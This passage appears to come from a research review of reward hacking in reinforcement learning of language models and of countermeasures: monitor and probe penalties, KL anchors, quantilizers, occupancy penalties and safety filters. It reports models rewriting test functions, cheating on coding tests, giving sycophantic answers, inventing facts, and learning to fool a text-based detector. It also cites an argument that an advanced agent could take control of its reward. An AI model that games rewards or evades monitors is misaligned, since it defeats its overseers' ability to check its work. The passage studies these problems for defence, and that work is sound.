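Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested more directly how reward from honest solutions affects hacking. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the test function. Both models tried to rewrite the function, failed, and went back to solving problems for a while. When solving earned too little reward, they tried rewriting again and succeeded. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner. On easier problems without a limit, Phi-4-mini never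 returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did.

### Sycophantic doctors and invented biographies

Wong and colleagues then combined their findings into designs that used a more sensitive monitor, easier problems, and either a more capable judge with a penalty or a probe with screening. They tested these designs in two settings unrelated to code.

In the medical setting, the model answers a patient who suggests a diagnosis, and the suggestion is wrong half of the time. The model earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for an incorrect answer that agrees with the patient. Training makes it more sycophantic, although correct answers would earn more. The basic probe penalty did not reduce this effect. The improved probe design cut the rate of sycophantic errors by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the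 loophole, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut the rate by 23.2 points without lowering accuracy. The probe achieved its reduction only when set so sensitively that it flagged 48% of non-sycophantic answers in a test. This was acceptable with screening, because a false alarm only removes an example from training.

The biography setting rewards a paragraph about a famous person for detail, factual accuracy and quality, but gives detail twice its proper weight. Without a monitor, the model learned to fill the paragraph with invented facts, and the share of claims that the checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%. The improved judge eliminated this behaviour, cutting its rate by 86.2 points, but the checker could still confirm only 32% of claims, compared with 49% for a model trained with the proper weights.

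The probe failed here, reducing the hacking rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in the test data but caught only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Easier problems and screening, which had helped elsewhere, made the result slightly worse.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that the improved monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November version reports that only some designs returned hacking to its level before training, and Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance. They also chose the thresholds for both settings using labelled examples of the hack, which designers wouldn't have for a hack they hadn't discovered.

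### A penalty that held, and one that didn't

HackTrace, the detector that Jiang and colleagues built, also reads the activations a model produces as it writes code, but it held up much better as a penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the penalty. For comparison, they used a *self-report probe*, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes" and reads the activations at that point. Some of the training problems had a wrong expected answer in their tests, so that no honest solution could pass. The table gives the share of passing solutions on new problems that cheated, averaged over the first 120 steps.

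| Size of the penalty (λ) | No penalty | HackTrace | Self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 81.3% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

At λ = 0.5, the HackTrace detector worked well, but the penalty still had no effect. The detector gave cheating solutions an average score of 0.88, so they kept a reward of 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Cheating therefore remained the best option on a problem with no honest way to pass. This doesn't explain why the self-report probe did better at that setting, and Jiang and colleagues leave the question open.

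Longer training pushed the HackTrace runs to extremes, much as lowering β did in the two-action example. Cheating disappeared by steps 260 to 360 at λ = 1, but rose to 94.8% at λ = 0.5. With the self-report probe at λ = 1, half of the passing solutions were still cheats late in training, though the six seeds varied widely.

A penalty of 10 kept cheating near zero throughout the runs, but false alarms then became the problem. One version of the self-report probe gave honest, passing solutions moderate scores, which reduced their reward by about 2 points on average when passing earned only 1. The policy began to submit nothing more often. The share of attempts with no solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. Jiang and colleagues largely fixed this by retraining the probe on more complete labels. Under the best version of HackTrace, cheating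 stayed below 1% in the late steps, but honest passes still declined, from 30.8% of attempts in the first 120 steps to 19.9%.

A detector based on word frequencies did far worse. At the start, it scored a cheating solution above an honest one 96% of the time. By step 240, with its score as the penalty, that had fallen to 14%, so it usually ranked honest solutions as more suspicious. Cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions in training. The model had changed the surface of its code, but the HackTrace detector, which was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of the cheating. Most of the cheating came from a few seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain. Another detector also read text, but it used the structure of the code and tests and which expected outputs appeared in the code. It remained effective for the same 240 steps, with about 1% cheating. A detector seems to last when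 the model can't easily remove the features it relies on without also giving up the cheating.

Jiang and colleagues worked under conditions that may have favoured the probes, so their results don't establish that probes are safe to train against. They had 133,009 labelled attempts to train their detectors on, including over 26,000 examples of the kinds of cheating they meant to catch. Their policy also had less opportunity to find weaknesses in the detectors. Each step used eight attempts at one problem, so even the longest runs involved fewer than 3,000 attempts, compared with about 102,000 responses in a full coding run by Wong and colleagues. Their prompt also told the model to pass the tests by any means and described recognising the test inputs as acceptable. Removing that permission cut the untrained model's rate of cheating from 22% to 0.9%. Cheating that a prompt invites may be easier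 to detect than cheating a model has discovered by itself.

### Changing the advantage instead of the score

Wu and Tang moved the penalty into the calculation of the advantage and avoided the need for labelled hacks. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, in which one sentence of each pair favours a shortcut and the other doesn't. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a direction, and the program scores each response by how far its activations point that way. It then compares the score with the rest of the group to get z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. Responses with a positive z have their reward multiplied by

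1 − α × σ(z)

where σ converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength. With α = 2, a hack worth 3.5 whose score is one standard deviation above average gets −1.6 instead. The program does this before it computes the group's average, so the advantages reflect the reduced rewards.

| Share of test responses that hacked | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
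| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 23.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Advantage modification | 24.9% | 15.1% | 18.1% | 16.0% |

Advantage modification beat a judge penalty on both models where Wu and Tang compared them. Nearly every group has an honest response above its average, so the method also takes reward from honest work. This did little harm in practice, since the method changed coding scores very little when the models had no access to the tests.

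With the penalty, between 15% and 25% of responses were still hacks after 200 steps. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut the rate for Phi-4-mini from 84.0% to 24.9%, but raising it further helped little. We would expect this pattern if the penalty had a blind spot. Wu and Tang found that training hardly changes the shortcut direction, but they tested this on models trained without the penalty, where changing the direction brought no benefit.

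### Can a penalty have errors that training can't exploit?

Defenders of safety rewards can reply that all of this is an argument against bad monitors. The simulated monitor with 90% accuracy still worked, because its errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 46 studies that trained a model with an imperfect checker, supports this reply. It concludes that the damage depends less on how often the checker is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly delay learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers with consistent errors and found that training could slow down, stall or collapse, depending on the type of error.

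The reply is correct but incomplete, because random checking alone isn't enough. Li and colleagues used the same coding environment and assumed a reliable check that took too many resources to run on every response. They ran it on a random third of the passing responses and gave each hack it caught a reward of −2.5. On a problem the model can't solve, a hack then earns an average of 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5, or about 1.5, while an honest failure earns 0.5. The check would have to catch more than half of the hacks to reverse that. Consistent with this calculation, between 36% and 56% of responses were still hacks late in training, depending on the seed and on whether the program checked whole groups or single responses.

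Using the same penalty and budget rule, Li and colleagues then checked the groups with the fewest passing responses first, where an uncaught hack has the largest advantage. Hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps on all three seeds, with about half as many checks, because there were soon fewer passing responses to examine. When a caught hack instead received the same 0.5 reward as an honest failure, choosing groups this way was no better than choosing at random. In a group of hacks and failures, every response then gets the same reward, so the update stops reinforcing the hacks but doesn't discourage them.

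Their design also shows where a designer could get random errors like those of the simulated monitors. A judge or a probe tends to give the same response the same score, so its mistakes depend on features of the response, which training can change. If a program instead picks a sample of responses for a reliable check, the policy can't influence which ones it picks. This assumes the check is reliable, though. A full set of hidden tests comes close for code, but for harmful advice or flattery, the most reliable check available is usually another judge or a person, and both have blind spots.

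Nobody has published a test of this at the scale of leading laboratories' training runs. Nearly all the studies in *Checking the Checkers* used Qwen models, rarely with more than 32 billion parameters and mostly on mathematics. Wong and colleagues used one model with 4 billion parameters and no chain of thought. A more capable model might find subtler weaknesses in a monitor, but it would also solve more problems honestly and so have less to gain from hacking. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

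To settle the question, experimenters could plant known loopholes in a small part of a full-scale training run, so that they could label every hack. One copy of the run would use a realistic monitor as a penalty. Another would use a simulated monitor that caught the same share of hacks and flagged the same share of honest work, but at random. Wong and colleagues matched their monitors only roughly, on overall accuracy, which combines missed hacks and false alarms. If both copies hacked equally often, the monitor's initial error rates would be the problem, and a better monitor or a larger penalty would fix it. If the copy with the realistic monitor hacked more than the other, and the gap grew as training continued, the policy would be exploiting the monitor's errors. A third copy, with the same realistic monitor used for screening instead of as a penalty, would show whether removing the penalty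 slows this exploitation. The experimenters would also need to test the monitor on a fixed set of known hacks throughout training, using the current model's activations if the monitor is a probe, because a run can appear free of hacks when the monitor is getting worse at detecting them.

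## Does staying close to a trusted policy keep behaviour safe?

Designers build monitors and reward models from examples of a model's existing outputs, so the errors that training exploits tend to lie in outputs the original model rarely produced. A KL penalty should help because a model that stays near its reference policy will seldom produce those outputs. But this only works if a policy at a small KL distance from the reference is nearly as safe as the reference. Experiments since 2022 only partly support that assumption, and two theoretical arguments show how it can fail.

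### Over-optimizing a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how reward changes as training moves a model away from its starting policy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the *gold* reward, as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. Finally, they trained a language model to maximize a proxy's score and tracked both that score and the gold reward.

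The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is at log d = a/b − 1, and the whole gain has gone by log d = a/b. The gain therefore disappears at e times the peak's value of d, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. Larger proxies and more comparison data improved the gold score. A larger language model gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

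Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its size, the gold score at any given distance from the initial model stayed the same. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping the run early. At the same distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

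*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO, whose loss includes the anchor. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, at the exact optimum, the gap between proxy and gold reward depends on 1/β and on the proxy's mean squared error. A designer can therefore narrow the gap by raising β, which strengthens the penalty, or by using a more accurate reward model.

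Results from later experiments conflict on whether the penalty has any effect beyond that of stopping training early. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards from a judge model, using either no penalty or one of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in all five settings.

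Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues got a better result from the penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. In a second test, a small judge model graded school mathematics. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty sizes and reported the best.

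Even where it works, the penalty limits only how much the policy changes. *Rate or Fate?* splits the KL divergence into three parts: probability moving between good and bad answers, among the good ones, and among the bad ones. A divergence of 2.76 nats could come entirely from a new writing style in good answers, or from a hack growing from 0.1% to 50% of answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the penalty guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the KL divergence stays small.

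### Catastrophic Goodhart

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the damage came from moving too far from the trusted policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a policy can also go wrong while hardly moving from it. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Suppose the reference policy gives some worthless output a probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000, when ordinary outputs score about 0. A new policy produces this output 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence is

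0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.082

The change adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the mean proxy reward, while the KL penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.008. 99% of answers are as good as before, and a developer who checked the KL divergence would see almost no difference from the trusted policy.

More extreme outputs make this even cheaper. In the table, outputs become ten thousand times rarer each time the score rises a hundredfold.

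| Score of the output | Probability in the reference policy | New probability | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.0013 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000017 |

Scores like these have a *heavy tail*, meaning the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) × P(score > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any target M and any positive ε, however small, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. If true quality does not have a heavy tail, the true quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference's as ε goes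 to zero, even if their proxy reward grows without limit.

With a *light tail*, high scores are too rare for this to work. If the chance of a score x is about e^(−x), an output that scores 10,000 has a probability of e^(−10,000), and raising it to 1% takes about 100 nats instead of 0.08. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tail is light, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean reward. Another of their theorems covers a proxy that is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both light-tailed. If true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero.

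Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly, but makes large errors on mediocre ones that average to zero. The very highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that the model overrates, so selecting more strongly for high scores stops improving quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect a dependence like this explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured.

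They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They tested two, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling), on random tokens and on text from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing like the output in the worked case. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that raising its probability to 1% would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and increase the average score by about 0.02.

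The search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. If a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, moving 1% of the probability can raise the expected reward by at most 0.01. But hacking can happen without a heavy tail, because when β is small, even a slight reward advantage is enough to overcome the prior, as the earlier formula showed.

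### A reference policy that only predicts

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is trustworthy. In practice it is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people would do, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this difference matters. Suppose people never take some action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is very good by this measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

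An imitator has to leave some probability on such actions, because it is uncertain what people would do in situations outside its training data. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates. It favours simpler hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it.

Suppose the trusted policy is a Bayesian imitator that has watched drone pilots who have never flown in snow. For every hypothesis about how they fly, a rival hypothesis predicts the same flying until the first snowfall and then whatever actions earn the most reward. The data fit both equally well, and the rival's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe snow, the reward and a search for a good plan. If that takes 100 bits, the rival keeps at least 2^(−100) of the original's weight. An agent that starts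 following the rival when it snows then adds at most 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. This limit applies to the total, however long the agent continues, so over a million actions the average is less than 0.0001 nats per action.

The theorem generalizes the example. Once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward from then on while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a bound. That bound depends on how short a program can describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to reach, not on how safely the imitated people behaved. More training data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues worry about this because an advanced agent might get near-maximal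 reward by taking control of whatever determines its reward.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a language model because the ideal imitator can't be built. The agent plays a teacher in a conversation and gets a higher reward when the student's replies have a more positive tone. Mixtral, an open model without instruction tuning, writes the student's part and serves as the reference policy for the teacher. They had trouble tuning a fixed KL penalty, so they built a network that can't exceed a set KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation.

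With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student gets a neutral score of 0.5, and mutual silence is easy to continue once it has started. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns, then stayed silent using little more of it. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time.

| Comparison of teachers | Preferred as the better teacher | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
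|---|---|---|
| Reference policy or 10-nat agent | reference, 84.7% | reference, 71.0% |
| Reference policy or 20-nat agent | reference, 88.7% | reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent or 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo judged these comparisons. With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to remarks like the student's with repeated silence even that often, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from people's than from that of the model imitating them. Longer conversations made the agent with a 20-nat budget silent more often, even though its KL divergence per token was lower, so a developer who monitors only the per-token average could miss the increase in silence.

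The experiment supports part of the theory. It shows that training can find a simple, odd behaviour to which the reference policy gave some probability, and settle into it while staying close to that policy. It doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The reference was also a raw pretrained model, which few developers would call trusted. A safety-tuned model would probably make silence less likely, but it would also have learned from a limited set of situations.

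Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain about what the pilots do in snow. Under one, they turn back 70% of the time and land 30%. Under the other, they turn back 40%, land 50% and circle 10%. The imitator turns back 40% of the time, lands 30% and never circles. It asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

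If the true hypothesis is in the set, a policy is always at least as far from this imitator as from the people it imitates. The imitator then gives zero probability to any action those people would never take, so no reward can make the policy take it. The imitator needs less help over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend substituting a handful of models when a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that tying an agent strongly to human behaviour may keep it from reaching its full ability.

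### Limiting the odds

In the worked case, the KL penalty was small because the new policy rarely produced the bad output, even though it did so 10,000 times as often as before. A *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, directly limits how much more likely an action can become. It ranks the reference policy's actions by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction, weighted by original probability. If that fraction is 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely. The output that scored 10,000 then has a probability of at most one in 10,000 and adds at most 1 to the mean reward, instead of 100.

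The limit also applies to harm, so a 1% quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much harm on average as the reference policy. Yet its KL divergence from that policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats, far more than the 0.08 nats of the policy that exploited the reward model. A developer who compared the two by KL divergence alone would choose the exploiting policy.

A factor of 100 gives little protection if the reference policy misbehaves once in 200 attempts, because the quantilizer could then misbehave half the time. The factor also compounds if the agent quantilizes each step separately. After ten steps, some sequences could be 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. To keep the factor at 100, the agent would have to quantilize over whole plans instead.

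The limit on harm also does not guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues analysed nearly the same procedure, choosing at random among outputs that score above a threshold on the proxy. They found that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, average quality returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises.

Gao and colleagues also tested a similar practical method, *best-of-n* sampling, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This makes any answer at most n times as likely as in a single draw. They tested n up to 60,000, and the gold score again rose before it fell. Best-of-n reached similar scores to reinforcement learning with far less KL divergence, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimization.

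### Penalizing the situations an agent reaches

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up over a long task. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show this with a simulated diabetes patient. An agent doses insulin under a proxy reward that gives too much weight to its cost. The agent learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its actions stay close to that policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

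Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations and actions that the two policies actually reach. They also replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average under the new policy of

(new probability / reference probability) − 1

In the worked case this comes to about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08, because the ratio enters directly instead of through a logarithm. Their objective is

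proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward there. They prove that if this objective is higher for the new policy than for the reference, the true reward has improved too. Suppose, in the worked case, that the reward model is right about every ordinary output and that those scores have a variance of 1. Then σ is about 10 and r is about 0.1. The penalty comes to about 100 and cancels the gain.

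They tested the method in five settings where training on the proxy alone leads to hacking. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the proxy is average speed, and self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps so that the motorway flows freely. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy reward only | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
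|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, however, the action penalty did no better than the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. Each result uses the penalty size that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't measure. Occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of sizes than action penalties, so choosing a size without knowing the true reward should be less risky with them.

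For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the last row shows only the small benefit of chi-squared over KL. The difference between the penalties should matter more for agents that use tools over many steps. Those agents would also need a second network to estimate how far the occupancies have diverged, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test this with language models.

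### Training without a reference

Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid hacking without a reference policy. They argue that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change in the answer changes the score a lot. Their method, *gradient regularization*, maximizes

proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where the gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the model's weights change, and γ sets the strength. The penalty guides training towards flatter regions, where they expect the proxy to be more accurate. It raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

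On the instruction-following test, the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate was 59.2% with gradient regularization and 52.8% with a KL penalty. On mathematics with the small judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.8% with gradient regularization and 55.5% with a KL penalty. When an automatic check replaced the judge, a KL penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularization raised it to 56.2%.

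The theory assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have, and the method could lead a model towards a hack in a flat region. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that an idealized version of the correction can vanish while the policy still gives wrong answers. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a related repair in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, keeping weight updates within directions taken from a clean run. The repair delayed shortcut use in mathematics.

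Gradient regularization makes the proxy more reliable, but it does nothing to preserve behaviour that the proxy doesn't measure. In the earlier example of two bug fixes with equal reward, only the anchor to the reference policy kept the harmless fix more likely. The results on mathematics and instruction following therefore don't show that gradient regularization could replace an anchor for safety.

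### Dropping or moving the anchor

Developers of reasoning models often omit the KL penalty, as the recipes that Lambert surveyed show. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and cite an earlier Kimi recipe that kept the penalty for stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001. The NVIDIA team also made the current policy the new reference when test scores fell or stopped improving, because a fixed reference increasingly held back learning.

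At that coefficient, the anchor barely discourages a shortcut that earns reward. Under either direction of the penalty, a reward advantage of less than 0.002 would raise an action's probability from one in a million to one in two. The anchor could still slow changes that earn no reward, but resets weaken that effect too.

The earlier example of a repeatedly updated reference showed that several rounds with resets give the same result as one round with a weaker penalty. In the general rule given by Ackermann and colleagues, i rounds with a penalty of β are equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/i. This holds for exact optimization, where outputs with equal reward still have the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy.

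Real training also changes behaviour in ways the reward doesn't favour. Suppose an unsafe action that has no effect on reward rises from 0.1% to 1% during a round, as a side effect of other learning. A fixed anchor keeps pulling the rate back towards 0.1%. If the anchor is reset to the current policy, it holds the rate at 1% and resists a return to 0.1%, because the accidental change is now part of the trusted policy.

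Ablations, which change one part of a training recipe at a time, show why developers accept this. In NVIDIA's tests, training without a penalty soon made the model's outputs much less varied, which hampers exploration. A small penalty helped, but so did two methods that don't use a reference policy. When the first run continued without a reset, its score on a programming benchmark dropped sharply. Training recovered after a reset.

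Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the gold standard.

| Win rate against reference summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Periodic resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, lowering β didn't work as well as resets at any value the researchers tried, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. The researchers attribute the difference to the flatter regions that training reaches late in each round. But on the instruction-following test, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for the other two.

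### Measuring what the anchor adds

NVIDIA's team tested mathematics, coding, science, puzzles and instruction following, and Ackermann and colleagues tested summaries, instruction following and mathematics. From these results, a developer can tell how dropping or moving the anchor affects ability and stability, but not how much caution the model loses.

Experimenters could test this by training four copies of one safety-trained model on the same long agent tasks. The first would have no anchor, the second a fixed anchor, and the third an anchor with periodic resets. The fourth would have a fixed anchor to an equally capable model without the safety training. The tasks would include two unsafe shortcuts that the starting model rarely takes, one that raises the reward and one that doesn't affect it. Both shortcuts should also appear in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues expect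 the reference policy to be least reliable.

The experimenters should compare the copies at equal task reward rather than after equal numbers of steps, when an anchored copy could look safer just because it had learned less. They also need to record how many times more likely each shortcut has become, since total KL divergence can hide this.

If the copy without an anchor were just as safe at the same task reward, the anchor would only be slowing training, and stopping earlier would work as well. If anchoring to the safe reference led to fewer unsafe shortcuts than anchoring to the other reference, the anchor would be transferring safe behaviour from the reference. If the copy with resets then took the unrewarded shortcut more often than the copy with a fixed anchor, and the gap grew with each reset, the resets would be removing that safe behaviour.

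## What the policy learns behind a filter, and what happens when the filter is removed

A reinforcement learner finds out that an action is bad mainly by taking it, and a working filter blocks unsafe actions. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent behind a filter never receives the negative reward for an unsafe action, so the action can look as good as a safe one and may well end up in the final policy. The main objection to filters is that, although the agent is safe while the filter is on, its policy may be unsafe if someone switches the filter off or reuses the policy in a system that doesn't have one.

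### How a blocked action gets its credit

Suppose a drone beside a wall can fly east into the wall or north past it. Flying north earns 1, and a crash would earn −10. The policy flies east with probability p, which depends on a single adjustable score. The slope of the average reward with respect to that score is

p(1 − p) × [reward credited to east − reward credited to north]

With no filter and p = 0.5, the slope is 0.25 × (−10 − 1) = −2.75, which pushes the policy strongly away from the wall. If a filter replaces every move east with a move north, and training credits the proposed move with the resulting reward, both moves earn 1 and the slope is zero. Training then never reduces how often the policy proposes flying into the wall, and without the filter it would still fly into the wall half the time. If the designers subtract 1 for every blocked move, the slope becomes −0.25, which again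 pushes the policy away from the wall, but much more weakly than a crash does.

The result depends on what the training program records after a blocked move. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options, which would work as follows for the drone.

| What the program records after blocking a move east | Learned value of east | Learned value of north |
|---|---|---|
| East, with the reward for north | 1 | 1 |
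| East, with the reward for north minus a penalty of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| North, with the reward for north | never updated | 1 |
| East with the penalty, and also north without it | 0 | 1 |

Recording only the executed action is accurate, but the agent then never corrects its first guess about flying east. If that guess was too high, the agent keeps proposing the move. Recording only executed actions also causes trouble for *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy. If the filter makes large changes, the record will contain many actions that the policy would rarely have chosen.

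Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone that moves in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. On the drone task, averaged over the algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than projection or masking, and the filter intervened less often. For both replacement and projection, adding a penalty for blocked actions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and the reward was higher than the average for agents trained without a filter. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because replacement changes the action more.

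A constant penalty was enough in these tests, although Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent might exploit it in other environments. Fewer interventions also don't prove that a policy would be safe without the filter, because an agent that proposes one fatal move per flight has a very low intervention rate.

### When many proposals become one action

Projection, which substitutes the nearest safe action, has the further problem that slightly unsafe and wildly unsafe proposals can earn the same reward. In the earlier example with a speed limit of 8 metres per second, proposals of 9, 12 and 20 all became 8, so all three earn the same even if the drone is rewarded for flying faster. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

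If a policy explores at random, aliasing can push its proposals into the unsafe range. Suppose the proposed speeds vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is the executed speed. At an average proposal of 8, half of the proposals fall below the limit, and the average executed speed is only 7.6. At an average of 10, nearly every proposal is cut back to exactly 8, which earns more. The push towards higher proposals is proportional to the share below the limit, which is 0.5 at an average of 8, 0.02 at 10 and 0.00003 at 12. The average therefore drifts upwards until the push is too weak to matter, and nothing pushes it back down, so the drone would routinely break the speed limit if the filter were removed.

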